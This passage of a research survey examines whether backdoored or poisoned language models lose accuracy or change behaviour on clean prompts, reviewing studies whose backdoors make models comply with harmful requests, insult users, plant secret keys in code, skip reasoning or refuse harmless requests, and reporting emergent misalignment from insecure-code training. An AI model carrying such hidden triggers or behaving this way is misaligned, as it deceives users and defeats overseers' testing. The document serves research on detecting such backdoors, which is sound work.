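The paper describes this as minimal degradation, with an average drop below 1.48%. That figure averages the three models, so Llama-2's gain offsets part of Qwen's loss. The description suits Llama-2, but Qwen got worse on six of the seven tests. If the researchers used the full test sets, Qwen's losses on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC Challenge each exceed three standard errors.

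The original model is a fairer baseline here than for fine-tuning, because editing uses no ordinary training data whose effect could be confused with the poison's. But comparing the edited model with the original doesn't separate the effect of the payload from the effect of editing itself. The researchers would need to insert a harmless association of similar strength into the same layer to do that. With only one edited version of each model, it's unclear whether Qwen is unusually fragile or this particular edit was unlucky.

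Jiang and colleagues write that these losses are much smaller than those from traditional fine-tuning attacks, but their benchmark table compares the edited models only with the originals. Qwen lost 3 points on MMLU, more than twice the largest loss among the 12 models in PoisonForge (1.4 points). The models and payloads differ, so this comparison can't establish which method does less damage, but it is a reason not to assume that editing always does. A better test would be to plant the same backdoor in the same chat model by editing and by fine-tuning, with plenty of ordinary data in the fine-tuning set, and compare clean scores once the two backdoors worked equally often.

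## Does step-by-step reasoning get worse?

Recalling a fact takes one step, while a maths problem can take twenty, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, its chance of completing *n* steps without an error is

$$P(\text{no error}) = p^n.$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting all 20 steps of a problem right. At 98% per step, the chance falls to 67%. A backdoor that lowers accuracy by one point on single-step questions could therefore lower it by 15 points on 20-step problems. A drop of only about 0.12 points per step is enough to lower accuracy on 20-step problems by 2 points.

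Real errors aren't independent. A model that misreads the question may get several steps wrong, and if errors cluster like this, more problems will be free of errors than the formula predicts. Models can also catch their own mistakes. A model that makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes half of those errors has a 90% chance of finishing 20 steps with no uncorrected errors. If fine-tuning stopped it from checking its work, that chance would fall to 82%, even though the model was no worse at any single step. *BadThink* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small disturbances to intermediate steps led to cascading errors.

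Fine-tuning can also change how much a model reasons. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write long working before they answer, often with checks and second attempts. *BoT* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that the reasoning model Marco-o1 scored 17% higher on MATH-500 than its base model but used 2.66 times as many tokens. A reasoning model fine-tuned on short worked solutions may learn to write short ones, whether or not the data is poisoned.

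### Backdoored models and their clean controls

Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *BadReasoner*, built a backdoor that makes a model's reasoning needlessly long. The trigger is the word "TODO", and repeating it makes the reasoning longer still. They fine-tuned five reasoning models on 300 examples, 200 of them poisoned, and trained clean controls on the original versions of the same 300. The table shows accuracy in per cent and average answer length in tokens on clean prompts, with the control listed before the backdoored model.

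| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 length | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 38 → 45 | 272 → 254 | 64 → 66 | 150 → 135 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 44 → 42 | 242 → 236 | 82 → 81 | 130 → 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 49 → 46 | 233 → 243 | 82 → 86 | 137 → 136 |
| Marco-o1 | 32 → 32 | 248 → 261 | 71 → 74 | 135 → 171 |
| QwQ-32B | 47 → 49 | 262 → 269 | 86 → 87 | 142 → 162 |

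On MATH-500, two backdoored models beat their controls, two did worse and one tied. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so even the 7-point gain is one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. The five differences have a standard deviation of 4 points, which is what chance alone would produce if about 16% of the answers switched between right and wrong. These results therefore don't show that the poison helped the 7B model or hurt the 32B one.

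Yi and colleagues also tested the controls, which have no backdoor, with one or two copies of "TODO" after each question. The controls' MATH-500 scores changed by anywhere from a 10-point loss to a 4-point gain, which gives another indication of the noise.

Some of the five models improved and others got worse, which is evidence against a large loss common to all of them. Treating the models as a random sample gives an average gain of 0.8 points on MATH-500, with a 95% interval from about a 4-point loss to a 6-point gain. These results are still consistent with a real loss of 2 or 3 points, or with opposite effects in different models.

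This payload may also do unusually little harm to performance on clean prompts. The poisoned examples contain correct reasoning with extra checks, written by a capable teacher model, so the backdoored models got some useful training that their controls did not. Poisoned examples with wrong reasoning might do more harm.

### A loss that the control shares

Adding one "TODO", the trigger, after the question raised the backdoored models' average accuracy on MATH-500 from 43% to 69% and lengthened their answers from about 250 tokens to 735. The models could evidently solve many more problems than they did on clean prompts, where they seem to have stopped too early.

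The training data probably taught the models to write short solutions, since most of the original worked solutions had no more than 500 tokens. The controls learned from the same kind of solutions. The longer solutions came from the teacher model, so their quality may have helped as well as their length.

Yi and colleagues don't report scores for the original models, but Zhu and colleagues measured 92.8% on MATH-500 for an unmodified DeepSeek-R1-7B. The backdoored model's 45% is 48 points lower. Fine-tuning in general accounts for a 55-point loss, and the poison for a 7-point gain that is probably noise. These figures are rough because the two studies used different test settings, and different rules for extracting the answers could account for some of the gap. But the jump from 43% to 69% happened within one study, so a good part of the loss is probably real.

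This backdoored copy looks far worse than the original DeepSeek-R1-7B. Comparing it with the clean control doesn't show this at all, because the control got worse too.

### Models taught to skip their thinking

The backdoor in *BoT* has the opposite payload. When the prompt ends with "What do you think?", the model answers without reasoning step by step. Zhu and colleagues planted the backdoor with either supervised fine-tuning or DPO, using 200 poisoned and 200 ordinary examples. They compared the backdoored models with the original models, not with clean controls.

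The table gives percentage accuracy on clean prompts. The grade-school test has 250 problems from GSM8K, and AIME 2024 has 30 hard competition problems. The average length, in tokens, comes from a separate set of 1,000 prompts.

| Version | Grade school | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, original | 92.4 | 92.8 | 55.5 | 1,957 |
| Supervised | 94.0 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 1,487 |
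| DPO | 91.6 | 93.8 | 53.3 | 1,898 |
| Marco-o1, original | 78.4 | 93.2 | 16.7 | 889 |
| Supervised | 80.4 | 89.0 | 16.7 | 904 |
| DPO | 83.6 | 91.5 | 16.7 | 1,185 |
| QwQ-32B, original | 97.2 | 90.6 | 50.0 | 1,919 |
| Supervised | 94.4 | 87.0 | 33.3 | 1,212 |
| DPO | 97.2 | 87.0 | 44.4 | 1,510 |

QwQ shows the clearest signs of damage. Each backdoored version lost 3.6 points on MATH-500, with 65 wrong answers instead of 47. The drop is about 1.8 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent, and 2.5 if a tenth of the answers changed between right and wrong. The supervised version also lost 16.7 points on AIME, a difference of only five problems.

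QwQ's reasoning also became shorter, by 37% with supervised fine-tuning and 21% with DPO. This could have contributed to its lost accuracy, since the loss was larger on harder problems, but two other models don't fit that explanation. The supervised version of DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote 24% less and lost no accuracy on MATH-500, perhaps because the original model may have written more than it needed for these problems. Marco-o1 lost a little accuracy with DPO despite writing a third more.

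The loss may also come from leakage, where the payload appears without the trigger. Zhu and colleagues define "clean accuracy" as the share of clean prompts on which the model still shows its reasoning, whether or not its answer is right. This share was between 96.4% and 100% across five models, so the payload appeared on at most 3.6% of clean prompts. The supervised QwQ skipped its reasoning on 3.2% of clean prompts, and its MATH-500 accuracy when triggered was 35.8%, about 55 points below the original's normal score. If accuracy fell that much whenever the payload leaked, leakage would lower the score by about 1.8 points, half of the observed loss. The DPO version lost just as much accuracy but leaked only 0.6% of the time, so leakage can't explain all of the loss.

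Zhu and colleagues tested poison rates from 10% to 90% on Marco-o1 and found that models trained with more poison more often skipped their reasoning on clean prompts. They chose 50% as a compromise, because lower rates weakened the backdoor.

### Fifteen questions

Liu and colleagues, like Yi and colleagues, planted a backdoor that makes reasoning longer. They fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 500 examples, 30% of them poisoned, and used two lengths of planted text. The unpoisoned examples contained reasoning from a model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. Training on these should shorten a reasoning model's answers less than training on the brief solutions in *BadReasoner*.

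In the paper's table of changes in accuracy on clean prompts, a negative number probably means a loss, although the paper's formula implies the opposite. The formula subtracts the backdoored model's score from the clean model's, which would make a loss positive. The formula for triggered prompts works the same way, yet one entry for a 7B model on GSM8K is −85.71. By that formula, the trigger raised the model's accuracy by 86 points, which is unlikely because the clean model would have had to fail more than 85% of the grade-school problems.

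On that reading, ten of the 24 results on clean prompts are losses, two are gains and twelve show no change. The average loss is 2.8 points on MATH-500 and 0.1 on GSM8K. The largest loss and the largest gain are both 13.3 points, and both occur in the 1.5B model on GSM8K.

These figures are very weak evidence, because Liu and colleagues used only 15 questions for each model and dataset, so a single answer changes the score by 6.7 points. Even if none of the 15 answers gets worse, the true share of answers that would get worse could be as high as 18%.

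Liu and colleagues also removed outliers and degenerate reasoning after each run. This may make the averages steadier, but if the backdoor sometimes made a model ramble or repeat itself on clean prompts, the screening would remove the evidence. They report how much longer the reasoning became with the trigger, but don't separately compare its length without the trigger.

### Rewards for correct answers

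*MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model so that, when a trigger is present, it reasons soundly but gives a wrong final answer. It uses supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. On clean prompts, part of the reward is for a correct final answer, which directly protects clean accuracy. No part of the reward measures whether the reasoning steps are valid.

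Zeng and colleagues trained three other attacks for comparison. One uses the same two training stages but only pairs the trigger with wrong answers. The other two, DecepChain and BadChain, teach misleading reasoning. Every attack used a poison rate of 5%. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K without the trigger.

| Model | Clean model | MirageBackdoor | Two stages only | DecepChain | BadChain |
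|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.1 | 66.6 | 55.0 | 66.6 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 | 73.8 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 73.9 | 77.0 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.4 | 79.8 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 80.7 | 54.1 |

Some of these differences are far too large to be noise from the choice of questions, unlike most of those in *BadReasoner*. MirageBackdoor raised accuracy by 7 points in one model and 11 in another, while the two-stage attack lowered it by 11 points in the smallest model.

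The gains probably come from training on the task. Zeng and colleagues call the baseline a clean model but don't specify whether it had the same training. The clean Llama-3.1-8B scored 11 points below the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, which suggests that something other than arithmetic lowered its score, perhaps the answer format. Some training on GSM8K would fix that, and three of the four attacks raised the 8B model's score to 81% or more. Comparing it with a clean model given the same training would show whether the poison reduced its accuracy.

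Training on clean data can also lower accuracy, and in one model it did so more than the backdoor had. When Zeng and colleagues trained the backdoored 1.5B model on another 1,000 clean examples, its GSM8K accuracy dropped from 66.6% to 62.0%, and to 59.0% when they added reinforcement learning.

The worst result is on MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, where DecepChain cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on clean prompts from 61.6% to 13.6%. The attack worked on only 16.4% of triggered prompts, so a backdoor can ruin a model's performance even when it mostly fails. However, DecepChain was a rival method in this test, so the researchers had little reason to tune it carefully.

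### Reasoning without words

Some experimental models reason by feeding lists of numbers from their internal layers back into themselves several times before answering, instead of writing out their steps. Parekh (2026) backdoored two such models, built on Llama 3.2, in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*. The 1B model scored 34.0% on GSM8K both before and after, and the 3B model went from 50.0% to 50.5%. A half-point rise is well within chance, even if Parekh used all 1,319 test questions. Scores on three other arithmetic tests also changed by no more than half a point.

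The attack's design makes a small loss plausible. Much of the planted behaviour is stored in the numbers that represent the trigger word, which clean prompts never use. Training adjusted these numbers with a learning rate 200 times higher than the rest of the model's, and gave clean examples three times the weight of poisoned ones. These models also always reason for six passes, so fine-tuning can't teach them to stop early, as it seems to have taught the models in *BadReasoner*.

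Nobody can read these models' reasoning to see whether it has changed, so final-answer accuracy is an even more important check on them than on models that write out their steps.

### What a correct answer can hide

A lucky guess raises final-answer accuracy as much as a careful solution does. The metric also doesn't measure wasted effort, such as a model using twice as many tokens to reach the same answer.

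Yi and colleagues measured answer length on clean prompts against a proper control, and some of their results suggest that the backdoor lengthens answers even without the trigger. On CoT-Flan, a collection of common-sense and logic problems, all five backdoored models wrote longer answers than their controls, by 22 to 74%. Yi and colleagues describe the length as basically unchanged, which is true on MATH-500 but not on CoT-Flan. The extra tokens may have helped, since the backdoored QwQ scored 86% on CoT-Flan and its control scored 52%. But a 7B model scored 70%, so something may have gone wrong with QwQ's control.

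Skipped checks are harder to detect, because a model can often solve an easy problem without them. When Zhu and colleagues used the trigger to make DeepSeek-R1-7B answer without reasoning, its accuracy fell by 3.2% of its normal value on basic maths problems and by 82.7% on the hardest. If a backdoor made a model slightly less thorough on clean prompts, accuracy on an easy benchmark such as GSM8K might not show it. Length is only a rough measure of how many checks a model makes. The checks planted in *BadReasoner* start with stock phrases such as "Let's double-check", so they would be easy to count on clean prompts, but the paper reports only the total length.

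A model can also give a correct answer that its stated steps don't support, so accuracy detects only some bad steps. *Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) describes backdoors that insert a false step, such as multiplying the correct result by some number. If the model also inserted such a step when answering a clean prompt, its answer would usually be wrong. But if it wrote the false step and then ignored it, the answer would still count as correct.

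Zeng and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the reasoning steps in backdoored models' GSM8K solutions were valid. On prompts without the trigger, between 92 and 97% of the solutions passed, and adding the trigger changed this by at most 1.2 points. The trigger therefore barely affected the reasoning, but we can't tell whether planting the backdoor did, because they don't give the pass rate for models without a backdoor.

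On clean prompts, the perplexity of the backdoored models' reasoning differed from that of the clean models by less than 1.5 for four models and fell from 20.1 to 16.3 for Llama-3.2-3B. This suggests that the text stayed fluent, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was correct.

The high pass rates also don't fit well with the accuracy scores. The backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B got 67% of clean GSM8K problems right, but GPT-5 judged 92% of its solutions valid. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a quarter of its solutions were judged valid but had answers marked wrong. The payload also pairs valid reasoning with a wrong answer, but leakage is unlikely to be the main cause because the clean model scored 66%. More likely, GPT-5 overlooked mistakes or the scoring program rejected correct answers. If GPT-5 overlooked that many mistakes, it could also have missed a moderate decline in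 reasoning quality.

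## Do refusals and other behaviour change when the trigger is absent?

A backdoored model can keep all of its maths ability and still start insulting users who never typed the trigger. Accuracy tests don't detect this because they only measure whether the model picks or computes the right answer.

A backdoor can affect a model's behaviour on clean prompts in three ways. The payload can appear without the trigger, the model can comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, and it can refuse harmless ones that it used to answer. These problems can occur separately. For example, a backdoor that inserts a brand name could do so in every answer without changing which requests the model refuses.

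Each problem therefore needs its own prompts. Testing for leakage requires prompts on which the payload could plausibly appear, since a backdoor that makes a model criticise Joe Biden is unlikely to affect its answers to arithmetic questions. Lost refusals only show up on harmful requests without the trigger, and over-refusal only on harmless requests. Preferably, some of the harmless requests should look dangerous, because almost no model refuses obviously harmless ones.

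The researcher also has to know how the same model behaved before the poisoning. For example, most of the untriggered compliance that Chen and colleagues found in their edited Vicuna-7B was there before the edit. If the model was fine-tuned, the researcher also needs a matched clean control, because training on harmless data can weaken refusals too.

### Leakage in ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues measured how often the payload appeared with and without the trigger in six models. The table gives both rates as percentages for the strongest backdoor of each kind in each model, with the untriggered rate first.

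| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 11 / 38 | 13 / 22 | 1 / 64 | 23 / 82 | 45 / 79 | 0 / 40 |
| Labelling harmful messages as safe | 13 / 100 | 1 / 100 | 14 / 100 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 70 | 8 / 96 |
| Negative tone about everything | 2 / 83 | 1 / 85 | 2 / 5 | 1 / 71 | 3 / 75 | 1 / 8 |
| Negative tone about one person | 0 / 95 | 0 / 63 | 3 / 92 | 0 / 97 | 0 / 55 | 0 / 100 |

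The two backdoors that change tone rarely affect answers when the trigger is absent. An untriggered rate of 1 to 3% on about 100 prompts is only one to three answers, and the judge model may have misread some of those. The low rate is less impressive for the general negative tone, because that backdoor rarely worked even with the trigger. The tone appeared on just 5% of triggered prompts in the 7B model and 8% in the 70B model.

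The refusal backdoors vary much more. OLMo complied with 1% of harmful requests without the trigger and 64% with it, which is close to what an attacker wants. Gemma already complied with 45% without the trigger, and the trigger added only 34 points.

These are total compliance rates, and some of that compliance may not come from the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained matched clean controls and report that untriggered rates generally stayed close to those of a clean model, except in the 8B and 12B refusal backdoors. They don't tabulate the controls' rates, so the poison's effect on Gemma can't be calculated. It would be 40 percentage points if the control complied with 5% of the requests, but only 10 if it complied with 35%.

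Leakage is still the more likely explanation for much of Gemma's 45%, because the refusals in its training data should have made it more cautious. The control was trained on the same refusals and may be more cautious than the original Gemma, so a full comparison would include the rates for the backdoored model, the control and the original.

The safety-labelling backdoor has the same problem on a smaller scale. The 7B model labelled 14% of harmful messages as safe without the trigger, but an unpoisoned classifier also mislabels some. The measure also covers only harmful messages, so it wouldn't show whether the model had started to flag harmless ones.

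Hughes and colleagues penalised their models for any change from a frozen copy of the original model on clean examples, a constraint that halved the benchmark scores of their 8B models. The penalty worked reasonably well for the general negative tone in the smaller models, where the tone appeared on about 68% of triggered prompts and 3% of clean ones. For refusals, it mostly stopped the backdoor from forming. The models refused only about 9% of triggered prompts on average, against 39% in similar runs without the penalty. They refused about 2% of untriggered prompts, but this rate was low only because there was hardly a backdoor left.

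### Compliance that was already there

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoored versions of LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B on 100 prompts per backdoor, with and without the trigger. Both are masked diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. The paper found one high rate of backdoor behaviour without the trigger, which it attributes to how the model normally responds.

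The backdoor that makes LLaDA comply with harmful requests had an 89% success rate with the trigger and 18% without it. Wang and colleagues attribute the 18% to the model's own compliance rather than the backdoor. This is plausible, because ordinary models also comply with some harmful requests. Results without the trigger are easier to interpret when the payload is something an unpoisoned model would almost never produce. For the backdoors that plant malicious code or chosen content, LLaDA's rate without the trigger was zero, and Dream's was 2% for code and 4% for content.

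Checking this explanation requires knowing how often the original LLaDA complies with the same 100 prompts. The paper doesn't report that rate, but another of its results suggests that the backdoor may have had some effect. To remove the backdoor, the researchers trained the model to answer triggered prompts as the backdoored model had answered clean ones. If the 18% were LLaDA's normal behaviour, the repaired model should comply with about 18% of triggered prompts, but it complied with 5%. The gap is nearly three standard errors if the two rates are treated as independent.

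The repair itself may have made the model more cautious, since any further training can change how often a model refuses. The 18% could therefore be entirely LLaDA's own compliance or partly leakage. Running the original model on 100 prompts would largely settle which.

### A refusal that spreads

BackdoorLLM, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, includes training sets that teach a model to refuse ordinary requests when the trigger is present. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) found in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* that models trained on these sets often gave the planted refusal without the trigger, especially in response to harmful prompts. They don't report how often this happened.

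The model already tends to refuse harmful requests, and the poisoned examples strengthen refusal in general as well as refusal after the trigger. The training set has 500 poisoned examples and 500 ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones only show the model answering harmless requests. No example shows the model declining a harmful request in its usual way, so the planted wording can replace its usual refusal even when the trigger is absent.

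Kim and colleagues tripled the size of the training set to fix this. They kept the original 1,000 examples and added 500 more ordinary instructions, 500 harmless requests with helpful answers and 500 harmful requests with normal refusals. They also added a copy of each harmful request with the trigger inserted and the normal refusal unchanged. This taught the models to use the planted refusal only when the trigger came with a harmless request. The poison rate fell from 50% to 16.7%.

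After the change, two 4B models with two triggers each gave the planted refusal on 97.5 to 100% of triggered prompts and 1.0 to 2.5% of clean ones (two to five out of 200). Some of the replies counted on clean prompts may not be refusals. The scoring program counts any reply that contains a phrase such as "sorry", "I do not" or "will not", so it would count a good letter of apology as a refusal.

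These figures show that the revised backdoors rarely leak on ordinary prompts. It is unclear how much the extra examples helped, because there is no matching rate from before the change and the 200 clean prompts come from BackdoorLLM's ordinary test set, while the problem was worst on harmful prompts.

### Copies of one model, from 4% to 64%

Kim and colleagues also gave their backdoored models 749 harmful requests without the trigger and used a classifier to count the harmful responses. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful, with arrows pointing from the backdoored model's result to its result after further fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

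| Payload | Trigger | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | Nonsense word | 47.5 → 38.9 | 37.4 → 33.5 |
| Insulting the user | Sentence about the year | 64.3 → 42.1 | 57.0 → 35.4 |
| Refusing harmless requests | Nonsense word | 6.8 → 14.6 | 4.4 → 7.7 |
| Refusing harmless requests | Sentence about the year | 4.4 → 9.4 | 1.2 → 3.5 |
| Inserting a secret key into code | Nonsense word | 23.1 → 37.9 | 24.8 → 26.8 |
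| Inserting a secret key into code | Sentence about the year | 23.4 → 35.4 | 24.8 → 28.2 |

The study doesn't report rates for the original Gemma and Qwen, so these figures don't directly measure a loss. But all six Gemma models started from the same original, and their rates on harmful requests without a trigger range from 4.4% to 64.3%. Whatever the original's rate was, at least one backdoored Gemma must have moved away from it by at least about 30 points, which is half the gap between the lowest and highest rates. The same reasoning gives about 28 points for Qwen.

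The training sets for the refusal backdoors contained hundreds of harmful requests with proper refusals, and the original training sets for the insult backdoors contained none. That difference alone could explain why the models with refusal backdoors were so much safer, without any effect from the payload. It can't explain the 17-point gap between the two insult backdoors in Gemma, which is more than six standard errors. Their training sets have the same size and payload, so the gap may come from the trigger, the choice of examples or ordinary variation between training runs.

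The insult may also have appeared on harmful prompts without the trigger. In a later experiment, Kim and colleagues added normal refusals to the insult data to prevent this, which suggests that it had been happening. The backdoored models gave the insult on only 2.0 to 4.5% of ordinary prompts without the trigger, but the rate might have been far higher on harmful prompts, and an average over ordinary prompts would not show that. The classifier may have counted some of the insults on harmful prompts as harmful responses.

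The numbers after the arrows are the best reason to require a clean control. A hundred harmless, unpoisoned examples raised the share of harmful responses from Gemma with the code backdoor by 12 to 15 percentage points.

There is some evidence that backdoors and refusals also share internal mechanisms. Kim and colleagues measured the average shift that the trigger causes in a model's activations, and compared its direction with four directions linked to refusal. An overlap of 0 means the two are unrelated, and an overlap of 1 means the shift lies entirely within the refusal directions. For backdoors whose payload was a refusal, the overlap was 0.62 in Gemma and 0.86 in Qwen, as one would expect. But it was also 0.40 and 0.59 for the insult backdoors, whose payload has no obvious connection to refusing. The overlap was much lower for the code backdoors, at 0.19 and 0.17.

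When the researchers deleted the direction of an insult backdoor from Gemma's weights, the share of harmful responses rose by 14 points, or by 6 if they protected the refusal directions. This doesn't prove that planting an insult backdoor weakens refusals, because removing a backdoor is a different operation, but it makes it less surprising that insult backdoors and refusals could affect each other.

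### Over-refusal

Models with refusal backdoors gave the fewest harmful responses in the table, between 1.2 and 6.8%. This could mean that they are safer or that they refuse too readily, and tests that use only harmful requests can't distinguish the two.

Those models used refusal-like wording on 1.0 to 2.5% of ordinary prompts, which is the closest thing here to a measure of over-refusal. That rate is reassuring about everyday requests, but over-refusal usually concerns requests that merely sound dangerous, like the XSTest question about killing a Python process. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Hughes and colleagues tested their models on a set of such requests.

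There is good reason to expect a backdoored model to refuse too much when the trigger is absent. An attacker who wants a model to comply with harmful requests only after the trigger will often train it to refuse the same requests without it, as Hughes and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues did in the experiments described earlier. These refusals hide the backdoor, but a model trained on hundreds of them alongside a few hundred ordinary answers may learn to refuse anything that contains a frightening word. The same could happen to the clean control if it trains on the same refusals, so a comparison with the control alone might show no change. The original model is therefore a more useful baseline for this question.

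The test would have to be fairly large, because even a small rise in over-refusal could annoy a lot of people. With 250 borderline prompts and a model that changes its decision on a tenth of them, a paired comparison could reliably detect only a rise of about 6 percentage points or more.

### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that the attacker did not put in the training data. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The paper calls this emergent misalignment.

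Betley and colleagues also trained backdoored models to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. On unrelated questions, these models gave misaligned answers with the trigger and seemed normal without it. The trigger thus brought out bad advice as well as the insecure code it was paired with in training. Tests that used only clean prompts or checked only for insecure code would have missed this broader misalignment.

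In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that something similar can happen when nobody plants a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then collected 100 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, the share of misaligned answers averaged less than 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 over three training runs.

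The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, standard questions | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4 | 22.3 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | under 0.4 | 25.0 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |

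The format instruction is harmless, and many programmers might write one like it, but it happens to resemble the prompts in the insecure part of the training data. The ordinary conversations apparently taught the models to behave well in conversation without changing their behaviour in anything that looked like coding. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data hardly reduced misalignment in GPT-4o, and some remained even at 5%.

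A second experiment trained models on safe recipes mixed with 10, 20 or 30% recipes for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The safe recipes were all for other dishes. None of these mixtures produced misaligned answers to the standard questions. The version of GPT-4o trained with 20% poisonous recipes also matched the original model on TruthfulQA, so a defender could not have detected the problem from that score. But when the researchers changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked about making a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned. The researchers chose these questions as illustrations, so they may not be typical, and the effect is much weaker than with code.

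Further training on good examples doesn't reliably remove misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained entirely on insecure code and fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

They also tested inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds to the bad training examples an instruction that makes the behaviour seem acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn it as part of its normal character. This too can create an accidental trigger. Instructions that resembled the original one brought out misaligned answers, even when they meant the opposite. All these measures did reduce misalignment, so they may still be worth using.

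### Is a prompt near the trigger clean?

A prompt is usually defined as clean if nobody chose its features as a trigger. This includes a question about a fishing trip, a request for an answer in Python format, and many prompts that closely resemble a deliberate trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained phrases such as "President Biden". The names Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which weren't part of the attack, also produced compliance rates of up to 97%. The model had learned something closer to "prominent American politician" than to any particular phrase. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern with paraphrases of "What do you think?" and with years that never appeared in the poisoned data.

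Sometimes almost any string can activate a backdoor. The 4B safety classifier in ToxScreen labelled 1% of harmful messages as safe without the trigger, but in a separate test, 97% of random strings also changed its label. The two figures may come from different versions of the backdoor. Even so, a model can perform almost perfectly on clean test prompts and fail when a user adds a typo or a stray word.

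This means that a model doesn't have one untriggered payload rate. If a share *q* of clean prompts resembles the trigger, the overall rate is

$$u = q\,u_{\text{near}} + (1-q)\,u_{\text{far}},$$

where $u_{\text{near}}$ and $u_{\text{far}}$ are the rates on clean prompts that do and don't resemble it. Take the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code, with rates of 22.3% and at most 0.4%. If one prompt in a hundred has the Python format, the overall rate is at most about 0.6%. If a company puts the model in a coding tool that formats every request that way, it is 22.3%. The weights are identical in both cases. (Real rates would probably be lower, because the eight questions were chosen to invite bad answers.)

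Most of the untriggered rates in this section are close to $u_{\text{far}}$, because clean test prompts are usually ordinary prompts without the trigger. These prompts tend to resemble the ordinary examples in a poisoned training set, so they test the model on inputs where the attacker has already trained it to behave normally. Researchers who know the trigger can improve the test by adding paraphrases of it, related topics and similar formats, and reporting those rates separately. They should run the same prompts on the clean control, because an odd format or a mention of a politician may change an unpoisoned model's answers too.

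An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't choose test prompts that are similar to it. The best available substitute is to test the model on the kinds of prompts it will receive in use, with the system prompt and output format of the product it will run in.

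## Why can a model score nearly the same and behave differently?

Perplexity is an average over tokens, and accuracy is an average over questions. Either can stay nearly the same when a model's behaviour changes, if the change affects only a few tokens or if gains and losses cancel out. This can also happen if the test contains no prompts that trigger the changed behaviour.

### One token in four hundred

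Suppose a model reads a harmful request followed by a 400-token refusal, and its perplexity on the refusal is 6.05. The total negative log-probability is 400 × ln 6.05, or about 720 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). The refusal starts with "I", and the model gives that token a probability of 0.95. A backdoor then lowers this probability to 0.05 and leaves the other 399 alone. The total rises by

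$$\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = \ln 19 \approx 2.94 \text{ nats},$$

and the perplexity becomes

$$6.05 \times e^{2.94/400} \approx 6.09.$$

The model's perplexity has risen by less than 1%, but it now opens its reply with "I" 1 time in 20, down from 19 in 20.

The other 399 probabilities can stay the same because the evaluator feeds the model the reference text. When the model predicts the second token, it has already read "I", so "can't help with that" is still a likely continuation. When the model writes its own reply, it also picks the first token. If it picks "Sure", it doesn't go on to write the refusal, even though it would still predict that refusal well after "I".

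A much larger change in perplexity can leave behaviour unchanged. If every token in the refusal became 10% less probable, the total would rise by 42 nats, 14 times as much as before, and perplexity would rise to 6.72. But the most likely token could still be the same at every position, in which case a model that always picks it would write the same refusal.

Most perplexity tests dilute the change even further because they use general text such as Wikipedia articles. If the refusal were part of a 100,000-token test, the 2.94 nats would raise perplexity by about 0.003%. Perplexity can therefore reveal that an edit has severely damaged a model, but not that it has switched off the model's refusals.

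A low probability for "I" doesn't prove that the model has stopped refusing, either, because it may now be starting refusals with "Sorry" instead. To find out, you have to read what the model writes.

### Ten answers lost, or 110

On a test of 1,000 questions, the original model might get 700 right and the backdoored model 690. The backdoored model may have lost ten right answers and gained none, or it may have lost 110 and gained 100. Accuracy falls from 70% to 69% either way, but the share of answers that flip between right and wrong is 1% in the first case and 21% in the second. In the second case, someone relying on the 700 answers the original model got right would find that about one in six is now wrong.

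The model with fewer changed answers shows stronger evidence of a loss, because the standard error of the difference is 0.3 points with 10 flips and 1.4 points with 210. A significance test would therefore detect a loss in the model that barely changed, but not in the one that changed a fifth of its answers.

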